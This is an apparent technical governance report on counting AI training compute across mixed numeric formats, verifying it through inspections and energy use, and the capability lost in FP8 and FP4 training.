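When an FP16 training job and an FP8 inference job run on the same chip, ordinary utilization figures do not separate them. The report is deliberately cautious and recommends counting all the work at the peak rate of the smallest format. If the chip spends 90% of its working time on FP16 and 10% on FP8, with equal utilization, this rule overstates the total by 82%. On a chip that also supports FP4, a small FP4 job could almost quadruple the count of a BF16 run. The report expects such sharing to be rare in frontier training. The problem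 can sometimes be avoided if an administrator has partitioned the chip, because NVIDIA's monitoring software can report separate readings for each part.

### Estimating operations from electricity use

An outsider without access to counters could try to infer the number of operations from the chips' energy use. A researcher tested this in two small experiments that trained real transformer models on random tokens.

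The first used a Jetson Orin Nano, a small single-board computer with an Nvidia chip. The researcher measured power and memory activity and calculated

C = (E − M − P × t) / e,

where E is the energy used above the idle level, M the energy for moving data to and from memory, P a fixed overhead power, t the duration and e the energy per operation. The researcher fitted the unknown constants on 14 jobs whose operation counts were known, then estimated the counts of seven others, and repeated this with 200 random divisions of the jobs. The average error was 4.5%, but in 59% of the divisions at least one estimate was off by more than 10%.

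The second experiment ran 88 different jobs on two V100s, data-centre chips from 2017. A formula using power, memory activity and traffic between the chips had a median error of 15.1%. Using power alone lowered the error to 12.9%, and a small neural network trained on all the signals lowered it to 10.4%.

The researcher then tried to deceive the system while using at most twice the normal chip time. Pausing a job for six seconds at three points made the monitoring program record it as four separate jobs. In an inspection regime, this could let a developer disguise one large run as several small ones. Unusually large batches and unusual attention-layer settings distorted the estimates themselves. The most effective strategy raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst single estimate was 41% too low. Limiting the chips' power had little effect.

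These errors are small enough to be interesting, but the experiments did not test the hardest part of the problem, which is a change of precision on the same chip. All the Jetson jobs ran in a 32-bit format and all the V100 jobs in a 16-bit one. The method depends on a fixed energy per operation, and an 8-bit operation normally needs less energy than a 16-bit one, so an estimator calibrated on BF16 would undercount an FP8 run. It would also count recomputation, which uses energy like any other arithmetic. Two chips on a workbench are also very different from a cluster of tens of thousands, and the same person designed both the estimator and the attacks.

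Energy could still provide a rough third estimate. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators derive chip-hours from a run's energy use and compare the result with the two declared counts. The AI Act already requires providers to document the energy consumption of their models.

### What could a rival's inspectors check?

Inspectors from a rival state would want to test each term of the formula without learning how the developer trains its models. This is much easier for some of the four terms than for others.

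| Input | Evidence that reveals little about the recipe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Site visits, sales and billing records | Chips at undeclared sites |
| Duration | Power meters, cloud usage records | Other work on the same cluster |
| Peak throughput | Chip model and datasheet | Depends on the numeric format |
| Utilization | On-chip counters, power use | Developer controls the counters |

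Chips and hours are the easiest parts of the count to check. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assesses 20 mechanisms and rates cloud billing records as deployable now, because cloud companies already log chip types, chip-hours, power and network use. These records do not cover a developer's own data centres, and a customer can split a run between several providers. Erben and colleagues add that the cloud provider may belong to the same company as the developer. If rival states were checking each other, an inspector would also have to trust a provider under the other government's control.

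Inspectors also need to know whether the chip-hours were used for training. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power and network traffic, but only when the operator cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested such software against operators who disguise their workloads. Power meters alone can detect a large, steadily running cluster but can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

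Counters would give a better estimate of utilization, and a table of average readings would disclose little about the model. But Nvidia designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers existing counters the proposed on-chip metering design most vulnerable to a hostile operator, because firmware can access them. Proposed alternatives include tracking operations with a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. These designs still need research, and Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, with another four years before enough of the new chips are in use.

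Even trustworthy counters would not show which numeric format a run used. Suppose inspectors count 20,000 GB200 chips, establish that a run lasted 60 days and obtain a reliable OFU of 30%. The run performed 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations if it was entirely in BF16, or 3.1 × 10²⁶ if it was entirely in FP4. Under an agreement with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the BF16 run would be legal and the FP4 run would exceed the limit threefold. To tell them apart, the inspectors would need the developer to disclose its mix of formats and let them profile a few training steps, which would expose part of the training recipe they had agreed not to see.

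## How do FP8 and FP4 training work, and how much faster are they?

When developers say they trained a model in FP8 or FP4, they usually mean that most of the matrix multiplications took inputs in that format. They leave some parts of the model in 16 or 32 bits because those parts lose too much accuracy with so few bits. Training is therefore slower than the format's peak throughput suggests, and readers can't tell from the format's name how much of the computation used each precision.

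### Sign, exponent and mantissa

A floating-point number works like scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, the exponent bits select a power of two, and the mantissa bits select a position between that power of two and the next. More exponent bits widen the range of values, and more mantissa bits make the steps between them finer. The name E4M3 means a format has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits.

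| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Steps from one power of two to the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 128 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 4 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 8 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 |

FP4 can represent 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. Its 16 possible bit patterns give only 15 different values because zero has two patterns.

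### Quantizing a block by hand

Most of a language model's weights are so small that converting them directly to FP4 would round them to zero. During the conversion, called quantization, the software therefore divides each short block of numbers by a shared scale factor before rounding, and stores the scale factor with the block. It chooses the scale so that the largest number in the block is at or near 6, the largest value FP4 can represent.

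For example, a block might contain the numbers 1.2, −0.44, 0.26 and 0.04. The largest is 1.2, so the scale factor is 1.2 / 6 = 0.2.

| Original | Divided by 0.2 | Nearest FP4 value | Multiplied by 0.2 again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6 | 6 | 1.2 |
| −0.44 | −2.2 | −2 | −0.4 |
| 0.26 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The smallest number rounds to zero. If the block also contained a 12, the scale factor would be 2, and all four original numbers would round to zero except 1.2, which would become 1. One extreme value can therefore make a whole block inaccurate, which is a good reason to keep blocks short.

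Nvidia's Blackwell chips support two versions of this scheme. MXFP4 is an open industry format and NVFP4 is Nvidia's own.

| | MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| Values per block | 32 | 16 |
| Scale factor of a block | A power of two | An FP8 number (E4M3) |
| Scale factor of the whole matrix | None | A 32-bit number |
| Storage per value | 4.25 bits | 4.5 bits |

In the example, MXFP4 cannot store a scale factor of 0.2, so it has to use 0.125 or 0.25. With 0.25, the four numbers become 1, −0.5, 0.25 and 0, so the largest is 17% too small. NVFP4 can store 0.203, which gives 1.22, −0.41, 0.30 and 0. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes the worst case for MXFP4, a block whose largest value is just above 3. The ideal scale factor is slightly more than 0.5, but the software rounds it up to 1, so the block can no longer use the values 4 and 6.

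NVFP4's block scale factors are finer than MXFP4's but have a narrower range, so it needs a second scale factor for the whole matrix. The software has to find the largest value in the matrix before it can quantize any of it, which takes time. The block scale factors also take up memory, as Huang, Chen and colleagues explain in *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* (2026), so both formats use more than four bits per value.

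In a matrix multiplication, the chip multiplies the 4-bit values of two blocks, adds up the products, and multiplies the sum by both scale factors. It keeps the running total in 32 bits. "FP4" therefore describes the inputs to the multiplications. The additions, which are half of the FLOP count, need more than four bits.

### Nvidia's FP4 recipe

Linear layers multiply activations by a matrix of weights. When Nvidia converted all of them to FP4 without other changes, training diverged, meaning the loss stopped falling and the model became useless. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* describes a recipe with several safeguards, which Nvidia tested by training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens.

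The most important safeguard is to leave about 15% of the linear layers in BF16, most of them at the end of the network. In the 12-billion-parameter model, these were the linear layers in the first two and last eight of its 62 blocks. The final layers had the largest rounding errors in their gradients, which the backward pass computes to determine how each weight should change. In a smaller test model, keeping the last four blocks in BF16 was enough for stable training, but keeping the first four was not.

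The recipe replaces ordinary rounding with stochastic rounding for gradients. Suppose many gradients equal 0.2 after scaling. Ordinary rounding turns all of them into 0, so their contribution to training is lost. Stochastic rounding randomly turns 40% of them into 0.5 and 60% into 0, which keeps the average at 0.2. Weights and activations keep ordinary rounding because stochastic rounding makes larger individual errors and caused the small test model to diverge when Nvidia applied it to them.

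Weights have a different problem, which is that the forward and backward passes can round the same weight to different values. The forward pass reads a weight matrix along its rows and the backward pass along its columns, so each weight belongs to two blocks. Suppose a weight of 0.26 is in one block where the largest value is 1.2 and another where it is 3. The scale factors are 0.2 and 0.5, so the weight becomes 0.3 in the forward pass but 0.25 in the backward pass. The backward pass then calculates gradients for a slightly different model from the one used in the forward pass. Two-dimensional scaling avoids this by giving each square of 16 × 16 weights a single scale factor. Activations and gradients keep blocks of 16 because they benefit more from fine scaling.

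The recipe handles extreme values with Hadamard transforms, the mixing step whose small overhead is estimated in an earlier section. A Hadamard transform replaces a group of numbers with scaled sums and differences of them. For example, it turns 8, 1, 0 and −1 into 4, 4, 5 and 3. This spreads the extreme value over the whole group, so a single scale factor suits all four numbers. The software transforms both inputs of a multiplication so that the two transforms cancel, and only the rounding errors change.

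Nvidia applies the transform to groups of 16 values, after flipping some signs at random, and only in the multiplication that calculates the weights' gradients. Groups of four gave a higher loss in the 12-billion-parameter model, and groups of 128 were hardly better than groups of 16. Transforming the inputs of the forward pass made the small test model worse.

Everything outside the linear layers stays in 16 or 32 bits, including the embeddings, the output step, normalization and the multiplications in attention that compare tokens. The optimizer also keeps a master copy of every weight in FP32. A single training step might change a weight of 1 by 0.0005. The next value after 1 is 1.5 in FP4 and about 1.008 in BF16, so either format would round the change away. The software instead adds the change to the master copy and makes new FP4 weights from that copy for later steps.

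### An FP4 run contains several formats

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists the formats for a mixture-of-experts model that the company describes as pretrained in NVFP4:

| Part of the model | Format |
|---|---|
| Linear layers not listed below, including most experts | NVFP4 |
| Last 15% of the network | BF16 |
| Linear layers around attention | BF16 |
| Layers that compress tokens for the experts and expand the results | BF16 |
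| Layers that predict several tokens ahead | BF16 |
| Output layers of the Mamba blocks | MXFP8 |
| Embeddings | BF16 |

MXFP8 is an 8-bit format that scales values in blocks of 32. Nvidia used it for the Mamba output layers because NVFP4 had rounded too many of their values to zero in smaller tests.

The share of operations in FP4 depends on which parts of the model stay in higher precision. Llama 3 8B, for example, is a dense model with 32 layers. On sequences of 8,192 tokens, about 71% of its required operations are in FP4 if the last four layers, the output step and the token comparisons in attention stay in BF16. NVIDIA also offers a more cautious recipe that uses FP4 only in the feed-forward layers, which lowers the share to about 66%. A developer could call both runs FP4, but a count that weights operations by bits would give different totals.

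### DeepSeek-V3's FP8 method

FP8 training needs fewer safeguards than FP4 training. DeepSeek-V3 used E4M3 for the inputs to all three multiplications in most linear layers. Earlier FP8 methods used E5M2 in the backward pass because gradients vary over a wider range. DeepSeek could use the more precise E4M3 throughout because it gave each block of values its own scale factor. Each block held 128 activations or 128 × 128 weights, more than an NVFP4 block holds.

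DeepSeek's H800 chips kept only about 14 bits of the running total in an FP8 multiplication. When DeepSeek multiplied two random matrices, with each result a sum of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. To reduce this error, its software moved the partial sum to the chip's general-purpose circuits after every 128 products and continued the total there in FP32. This adds only a few operations for every 128 multiply-and-adds, so it has very little effect on the FLOP count.

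DeepSeek-V3 did most of its arithmetic in FP8, but it also used at least three other formats. As in Nvidia's recipe, it kept the embeddings, output step, normalization and attention in 16 or 32 bits, and it did the same for the part of the network that selects experts. The master weights were in FP32. It stored some activations in an unusual 12-bit format because the backward pass through attention was sensitive to errors in them.

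### Peak and realized speedups

Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 both belong to its Blackwell generation. On both, peak throughput in FP8 is twice that in BF16. Peak throughput in FP4 is four times the BF16 figure on the GB200 and six times on the GB300.

NVIDIA's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference* gives Rubin, the company's next generation, a peak NVFP4 speed of 35,000 trillion FLOP/s for training and 50,000 trillion for inference. Using the inference figure in the hardware formula for a training run would overstate the total by 43%.

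Measured speedups are much smaller than the peaks suggest. The table combines three sets of tests, each comparing formats on the same type of chip. The first two rows come from NVIDIA's *Using NVFP4 Low Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy*. The next four come from NVIDIA's tests of the recipe that uses FP4 only in the feed-forward layers. The last two come from Hu (2026), *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*.

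| Model and chip | Change of format | Peak speedup | Measured speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Blackwell | BF16 to FP8 | 2 | 1.33 |
| Llama 3 8B, Blackwell | BF16 to NVFP4 | 4 | 1.59 |
| Llama 3 8B, GB200 | FP8 to NVFP4 | 2 | 1.35 |
| Llama 3 8B, GB300 | FP8 to NVFP4 | 3 | 1.31 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, GB200 | FP8 to NVFP4 | 2 | 1.44 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, GB300 | FP8 to NVFP4 | 3 | 1.73 |
| Llama-type 8B, GB200 | BF16 to NVFP4, Nvidia's software | 4 | 1.47 |
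| Llama-type 8B, GB200 | BF16 to MXFP4, Hu's software | 4 | 2.01 |

Much of the gap comes from the operations that stay in BF16. The test in the second row kept the last four layers in BF16, so about 71% of the operations were in FP4 if the run otherwise followed Nvidia's recipe. If those ran four times as fast and the other 29% did not speed up, the calculation would take 0.71 / 4 + 0.29 = 0.47 of the original time. Training would then be only about 2.1 times as fast as in BF16, even with no delays from moving data. The measured speedup of 1.59 is fairly good by that standard. However, FP4 also saved enough memory for Nvidia to double the number of sequences each chip processed at once, which probably helped.

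Larger models speed up more because matrix multiplications take up a larger share of their training time. For the 405-billion-parameter model, the GB300's higher peak FP4 throughput raised the speedup from 1.44 times to 1.73 times. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it made no useful difference.

Quantization also takes time. Before each multiplication, the software has to find the largest value in every block, calculate the scale factors, round the values and arrange them in the order in which the chip reads them. If each step writes its results to memory and the next step reads them back, the delays can cancel much of the gain from faster arithmetic. Hu combined these steps with the neighbouring calculations, a technique called kernel fusion, so that more data stayed on the chip.

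Training with Hu's software reached 37,900 tokens per second per chip in MXFP4 and 32,500 in NVFP4, compared with 27,600 for Nvidia's standard NVFP4 software and 18,800 for BF16. MXFP4 was faster because the software can quantize a block as soon as it has 32 values, while standard NVFP4 requires finding the largest value in the whole matrix first. The fastest version had a clearly higher loss than BF16, but adding a Hadamard transform removed most of that gap and reduced speed by less than 2%.

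The twofold speedup over BF16 reflects other differences between the runs as well as the format. Hu's software processed four sequences at a time on each chip, compared with two in the BF16 run. The BF16 run also recomputed the activations of more layers, though that added only about 3% to its operations. Hu's figures do show that software had been slowing FP4 training considerably, so the speedups in the table could still rise without any change to the chips.

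### Where the 1.9 comes from

NVIDIA also reports that training Llama 3.1 405B was 1.9 times as fast with NVFP4 as with FP8. The figure comes from MLPerf, a set of industry benchmarks in which companies train a given model to a fixed level of quality as fast as they can. A cluster of 512 GB300 chips finished in 64.6 minutes using NVFP4. NVIDIA had obtained the FP8 result in the previous round, on 512 GB200 chips. The two runs therefore differed in chip and software as well as format.

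With GB200 chips in both rounds, NVIDIA reports a speedup of up to 1.4x, which still includes software improvements. The newer chip accounts for most of the rest of the 1.9x speedup. In the tests that used FP4 only for feed-forward layers, the GB300 ran Llama 3.1 405B about 35% faster than the GB200 even in FP8, where both chips have the same peak speed. Huang and colleagues repeat the 1.9x figure as a comparison of NVFP4 with FP8 and do not mention the change of chip. NVIDIA also advertises a 7x speedup for matrix multiplication, but this compares FP4 on the GB300 with FP8 on the older Hopper generation.

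Utilization can fall substantially with a faster format. In the GB300 test with Llama 3.1 405B, each chip averaged 2,103 trillion FLOP/s in FP8 and 3,633 trillion in NVFP4. These rates are 42% of the chip's FP8 peak and 24% of its FP4 peak. An auditor who assumed 42% utilization for the FP4 run would overestimate its operations by about 74%.

### Which released models used FP4?

In August 2025, NVIDIA's *NVFP4 Trains with Precision of 16-Bit and Speed and Efficiency of 4-Bit* still described FP4 training as "in the research phase." NVIDIA has since released two large models it pretrained with NVFP4. Nemotron 3 Super has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, and trained on 25 trillion tokens. Nemotron 3 Ultra, whose operations an earlier section counted, is larger, and NVIDIA calls it the largest demonstration of stable NVFP4 training it knows of. The company kept the last 16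 of Ultra's 108 layers in higher precision, along with the same special layers as in Super.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | 6ND, with active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter test model | 10 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 25 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

All three are below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Larger FP4 runs may exist, since developers of closed models seldom publish their formats.

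DeepSeek-V4 also uses FP4, but DeepSeek introduced it only after pretraining, through quantization-aware training. This method rounds the weights during training as they will be rounded in the finished model, so the model learns to work with the coarser values. DeepSeek applied it to the expert weights, using MXFP4. It also used FP4 for the calculation that selects which parts of a long text the model attends to.

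Multiplications with the expert weights still ran in FP8 during these training steps. The software rounded each weight from FP32 to FP4, then converted it to FP8 before multiplying. Converting from FP4 to FP8 loses no information because FP8 has enough extra range to absorb the scale factors. For example, a weight stored as 1.5 with a scale factor of 0.25 becomes exactly 0.375. DeepSeek says the whole procedure could reuse its existing FP8 training software, which suggests that it also pretrained the model in FP8.

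When the model generated text for reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used the FP4 weights directly. This reduced how much data the chips had to read but did not raise their peak throughput, because on current hardware, multiplying an FP4 number by an FP8 number is no faster than multiplying two FP8 numbers.

Secondary accounts can misstate these details. Huang and colleagues write that DeepSeek-V4 uses NVFP4, with blocks of 16, but DeepSeek describes using MXFP4, with blocks of 32. They also report that the experts in OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models have MXFP4 weights, again from quantization-aware training. The format of a downloaded model is therefore weak evidence of how its developer trained it. Nvidia, for example, offers the finished Nemotron 3 Super in NVFP4, FP8 and BF16.

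FP4 adoption began earlier than past formats might have suggested. In *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025), Epoch AI found that FP16, an older 16-bit format, and BF16 each took about three years to reach half of new models and up to five to become the default. Based on that pattern, Epoch AI expected FP8 to become standard by around 2028 and thought 4-bit training might follow if developers could make it stable. Nvidia pretrained Nemotron 3 Ultra in FP4 while FP8 was still spreading. This doesn't show widespread adoption, though, because Nvidia is a single company that also designed the format and sells the chips that run it.

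A wider shift would also be slow to show up in the available data. Epoch AI could identify the training format of only 272 of the 837 notable models in its database, and had particular trouble with recent well-known ones. It also classifies a mixed run by its lower-precision format, so Nemotron 3 Super would count as an FP4 model even though it also has layers in BF16.

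## How much capability is lost when training uses fewer bits?

Counting FLOPs equally at every precision ignores any reduction in capability from coarser arithmetic. To measure this effect, researchers train the same model in two formats and compare the results. In the largest published tests, the models' losses differ by about 1–1.5%, and their benchmark scores barely differ. But loss falls so slowly as compute grows that even a small gap in loss can correspond to a lot of compute.

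Most of this work starts from the Chinchilla paper's formula for loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, N, and the third is the loss from having too few training tokens, D. Researchers fit the constants to the results of many small runs. The formula has no term for numeric format.

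### A low-precision model as a smaller model

*Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner et al., 2024) presented the first scaling law that covers training precision. It proposed that a low-precision model behaves like a high-precision model with fewer parameters. That smaller number, called the effective parameter count, replaces the parameter count N in the loss formula.

To measure it, they trained 465 models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. They varied the precision of the weights, the activations and the attention cache (the stored information about earlier tokens), and then checked their predictions on models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. When all three parts use P bits, the paper gives the effective parameter count as roughly

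N(1 − e^(−P/γ))³,

where a larger γ means that the model is more sensitive to rounding. The first few bits matter most, and the benefit of each further bit shrinks quickly.

This formula is a simplification, which matters a lot at 4 bits. With the average of the three fitted values of γ, 1.95, it gives an effective share of 66% at 4 bits, 95% at 8 bits and 99.9% at 16 bits. But an appendix explains that the actual fit also had an offset, n, for each part of the model, so that each part keeps a share of 1 − e^(n − P/γ). Including the offsets gives very different results:

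| Part of the model | γ | n | Share at 4 bits | Share at 8 bits | Share at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2.67 | 0.30 | 70% | 93% | 99.7% |
| Activations | 2.21 | 1.41 | 33% | 89% | 99.7% |
| Attention cache | 0.96 | 2.42 | 83% | 99.7% | 100% |
| All three multiplied | | | 19% | 83% | 99.4% |

The version with offsets is almost certainly correct, because it reproduces the paper's conclusion that 7–8 bits make the best use of a budget measured in bits. Without the offsets, the best precision would be below 4 bits. The full fit implies that a 4-bit model with 10 billion parameters performs like a 16-bit model with 1.9 billion.

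That is a very large loss, and most of it comes from the activations. In these experiments, all the activations in a matrix shared one scale factor, whereas NVFP4 has one for every 16 values. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that sharing one scale factor may explain part of the activations' sensitivity, but activations were still more sensitive than weights when both had equally fine scaling.

The experiments also differed from real low-precision training. The researchers simulated the rounding on ordinary hardware, applied it only in the forward pass, which is a third of the arithmetic, and fitted the law to integer formats. When they trained larger models in floating-point formats, the results followed the predicted trend, but the 4-bit model did noticeably better than the law predicted. They warn that their constants depend on the architecture and the data, and regard the general trends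 as their main finding.

The researchers chose the effective-parameters model partly for its simplicity. It explained 82% of the variation in loss on runs held back for testing, while a version in which low precision also reduced the effective amount of data explained 84%.

### Better methods lose much less

*QuEST* (Panferov, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that much of the loss at 4 bits was avoidable. Its method applies a Hadamard transform to spread out extreme values before rounding, then chooses the scale that minimizes average error. In the backward pass, it ignores the gradients of values that rounding changed too much. With models of up to 800 million parameters, the effective share was 70% at 4 bits and 102% at 8 bits, so there was no measurable loss at 8 bits.

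QuEST also used integers for its main results and kept the backward pass in 16 bits. *Quartet* (Castro, Panferov and colleagues, 2025) moved all three multiplications of each linear layer to MXFP4. Its scaling law treats rounding in the forward pass as if the model had fewer parameters, because rounding makes the model cruder. It treats rounding in the backward pass as if the model had seen less data, because the gradients become less reliable and the model learns less from each token. The law therefore multiplies the parameter count N by one efficiency factor and the token count D by another.

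The measurements support this distinction. In the forward pass, rounding to the nearest value kept 61% of the parameters' value, while stochastic rounding kept only 44%. In the backward pass, stochastic rounding kept 85% of the data's value in long runs, while QuEST's rounding method, the best for the forward pass, kept only 18%. This also explains why Nvidia's FP4 recipe uses stochastic rounding only for gradients.

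The full Quartet method kept 64% of the parameters and 94% of the data. Older methods did far worse with the same number of bits:

| Method | 4-bit format | Rounded passes | Parameters kept | Data kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Integer | Forward | 19% | not measured |
| QuEST | Integer | Forward | 70% | not measured |
| LUQ, an earlier method | Integer | Both | 50% | 15% |
| LUQ | FP4 | Both | 1% | 9% |
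| Quartet | MXFP4 | Both | 64% | 94% |

The number of bits alone is therefore a poor predictor of how much capability a run loses. Two developers could train the same model in FP4 on the same number of tokens, and one could end up with a useless model.

Multiplying Quartet's two shares gives a first estimate that a FLOP in MXFP4 is worth 60% of one in FP8, which Castro and colleagues treat as lossless. But they fitted the factors for this comparison on models with only 30 million parameters, and used a 7-billion-parameter model mainly to check that training remained stable.

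### Tests with billions of parameters

In the longest published comparison, Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and again in FP8. According to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, the NVFP4 model's loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's for most of the run. The gap widened to slightly more than 1.5% in the last fifth, when Nvidia gradually reduced the learning rate.

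The benchmark scores show no clear loss:

| Benchmark | Subject | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 77.36 | 76.57 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder general knowledge | 62.62 | 62.58 |
| AGIEval | Exam questions | 67.01 | 70.31 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 89.08 | 92.27 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 83.32 | 81.48 |
| HumanEval+ | Programming | 59.93 | 57.43 |
| MBPP+ | Programming | 59.11 | 55.91 |

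Of the 14 benchmarks Nvidia lists, the NVFP4 model scored lower on eight, higher on five and the same on one. Both models averaged 74.3. NVFP4 was clearly behind only in programming, by about three points. Nvidia suspects noise, because the score on one programming benchmark, MBPP+, dropped at the last saved copy of the model. That is plausible, but noise can also produce good results, and it probably explains NVFP4's three-point lead in school mathematics.

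The comparison uses FP8 as its baseline, so it leaves out anything lost by FP8 itself. Nvidia also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in BF16, NVFP4 and MXFP4. The loss was about 1.5% higher in NVFP4 than in BF16, and about 2.5% higher in MXFP4. When Nvidia trained the MXFP4 model on more data, it took 36% more tokens to match NVFP4's loss. Both formats have 4-bit values and the same peak throughput, so a count weighted by bits would give their operations equal weight, even though MXFP4 needed about a third more of them to reach the same loss.

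Newer recipes have narrowed the gap. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them on an 8-billion-parameter dense model and on a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, then combines the best parts into a recipe called Mosaic. The largest improvement came from better-chosen scale factors in the backward pass together with a method of rounding gradients that, like stochastic rounding, is right on average but makes smaller individual errors.

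| Model | Tokens | Baseline | Format and recipe | Final loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 10 trillion | FP8 | NVFP4, Nvidia's 2025 recipe | just over 1.5% |
| 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | MXFP4, Nvidia's 2025 recipe | about 2.5% |
| 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | NVFP4, Nvidia's 2025 recipe | about 1.5% |
| 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | NVFP4, Mosaic | under 1.2% |
| 30 billion, mixture of experts | 1 trillion | BF16 | NVFP4, Nvidia's 2025 recipe | about 1.2% |
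| 30 billion, mixture of experts | 1 trillion | BF16 | NVFP4, Mosaic | under 0.81% |

These differences are larger than the variation between repeated runs. Agrusa and colleagues repeated the runs with Nvidia's 2025 recipe three times, and the final losses differed by less than 0.07%. All the runs in the table kept some layers in BF16, most of them about 15% of the network, so the results show how much is lost in a typical mixed-precision run. A run entirely in FP4 would do worse and might fail altogether. When Agrusa and colleagues converted every linear layer of the 8-billion-parameter model to NVFP4, training diverged after about 300 billion tokens, even with the Mosaic recipe.

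### Do longer runs lose more?

Frontier developers train on far more data than any of the scaling-law experiments used, so it matters whether the loss gap grows with the number of tokens. The published laws differ on this. In Kumar and colleagues' law, the extra loss from low precision depends on model size but not on the amount of data, whereas in Quartet's law, part of the extra loss arises because the model learns less per token, and that part shrinks as the data grows.

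*Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (2025), by researchers at Tencent and several universities, points the other way. They trained 366 models, most of them with 41 to 679 million parameters, and found that Kumar and colleagues' law fitted low-bit floating-point formats poorly. Their own law adds a term to the ordinary loss formula:

extra loss = (D^β / N^α) × log₂ b / (γ (x + 0.5)^δ (m + 0.5)^ν),

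where x is the number of exponent bits, m the number of mantissa bits and b the number of values that share a scale factor. The extra loss grows with the number of tokens and shrinks with the size of the model. The researchers' explanation is that a small model trained on a lot of data has packed more knowledge into each weight, so rounding a weight does more damage.

Under this law, beyond some amount of data, the extra loss grows faster than the ordinary loss falls, so more training makes the model worse. For a model with a billion parameters, the researchers estimate this point at 1,730 trillion tokens in BF16, 27 trillion in FP8 and only 0.4 trillion in FP4. If this held generally, a model trained with more FLOPs could be less capable.

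Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter run suggests that the FP4 limit is not general. Even if the limit grew in proportion to model size, it would be 4.8 trillion tokens for that model, but the NVFP4 loss stayed close to the FP8 loss through 10 trillion tokens, most likely because Nvidia's recipe is better. The Tencent study rounded to the nearest value in every linear layer, without using stochastic rounding for gradients or keeping some layers in BF16. It also rounded only one of the two inputs to each multiplication, a setup that no current chip could run at full FP4 speed.

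The general direction may still be right, since the loss gap grew throughout training in Agrusa and colleagues' tests with every layer in FP4, whichever backward-pass method they used. In their tests, the ranking of recipes also did not settle until well after 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. Kumar and colleagues stopped at 26 billion tokens, and Panferov and colleagues at 80 billion. Small, short experiments are good for finding recipes that fail badly, but they are a weak basis for predicting a 1% loss gap after 20 trillion tokens.

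Longer training has a clearer effect when a model is rounded after training. Kumar and colleagues took models trained in BF16 and then reduced the precision of their weights. Rounding did more damage to models trained on more tokens, and with enough data, extra training made the rounded model worse. Models trained in low precision from the start degraded less when rounded later. So the capability of a model served to customers in 4 bits can depend on its training format in a way that its BF16 loss would not show.

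### Converting a loss gap into compute

To compare the 1.5% gap with a compute threshold, we need to estimate how much less compute a high-precision run could have used and still reached the FP4 model's loss. This estimate requires a fitted version of the Chinchilla formula.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, produced one by recovering 240 data points from a figure in the Chinchilla paper and fitting the formula again. They did this because the original fit was faulty: the fitting software had stopped too early, and the paper had rounded its constants too much. Their version is

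L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

For Nvidia's model, with N = 1.2 × 10¹⁰ and D = 10¹³, this gives

L = 1.817 + 0.150 + 0.037 = 2.004.

A gap of 1.5% is then 0.030, which means that the FP4 model gives the correct next token a probability about 3% lower, on average, than the FP8 model does. But more parameters and data can reduce only the last two terms, which add up to 0.187, and the gap is 16% of that.

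If Nvidia had trained a smaller FP8 model on proportionally less data, it would have matched the FP4 model's loss with 65% of the parameters and 65% of the tokens, or about 7.9 billion parameters and 6.5 trillion tokens. That run would have needed 43% as many operations. The FP4 run used 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, but by this measure its capability-relevant compute was only 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, lower by a factor of 2.3.

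If we instead ask how much larger the FP4 run would have to be to catch up with the FP8 run, the factor is 2.7, because each further reduction in loss costs more than the last. A rough estimate of two to three times therefore survives a careful calculation. It depends heavily on the assumptions, though:

| How the FP8 run is made smaller | Besiroglu and colleagues' constants | Original Chinchilla constants |
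|---|---|---|
| Fewer parameters, same tokens | 1.7 times less compute | 1.7 times less |
| Both reduced equally | 2.3 times less | 2.1 times less |
| Fewer tokens, same parameters | 5.1 times less | 2.9 times less |

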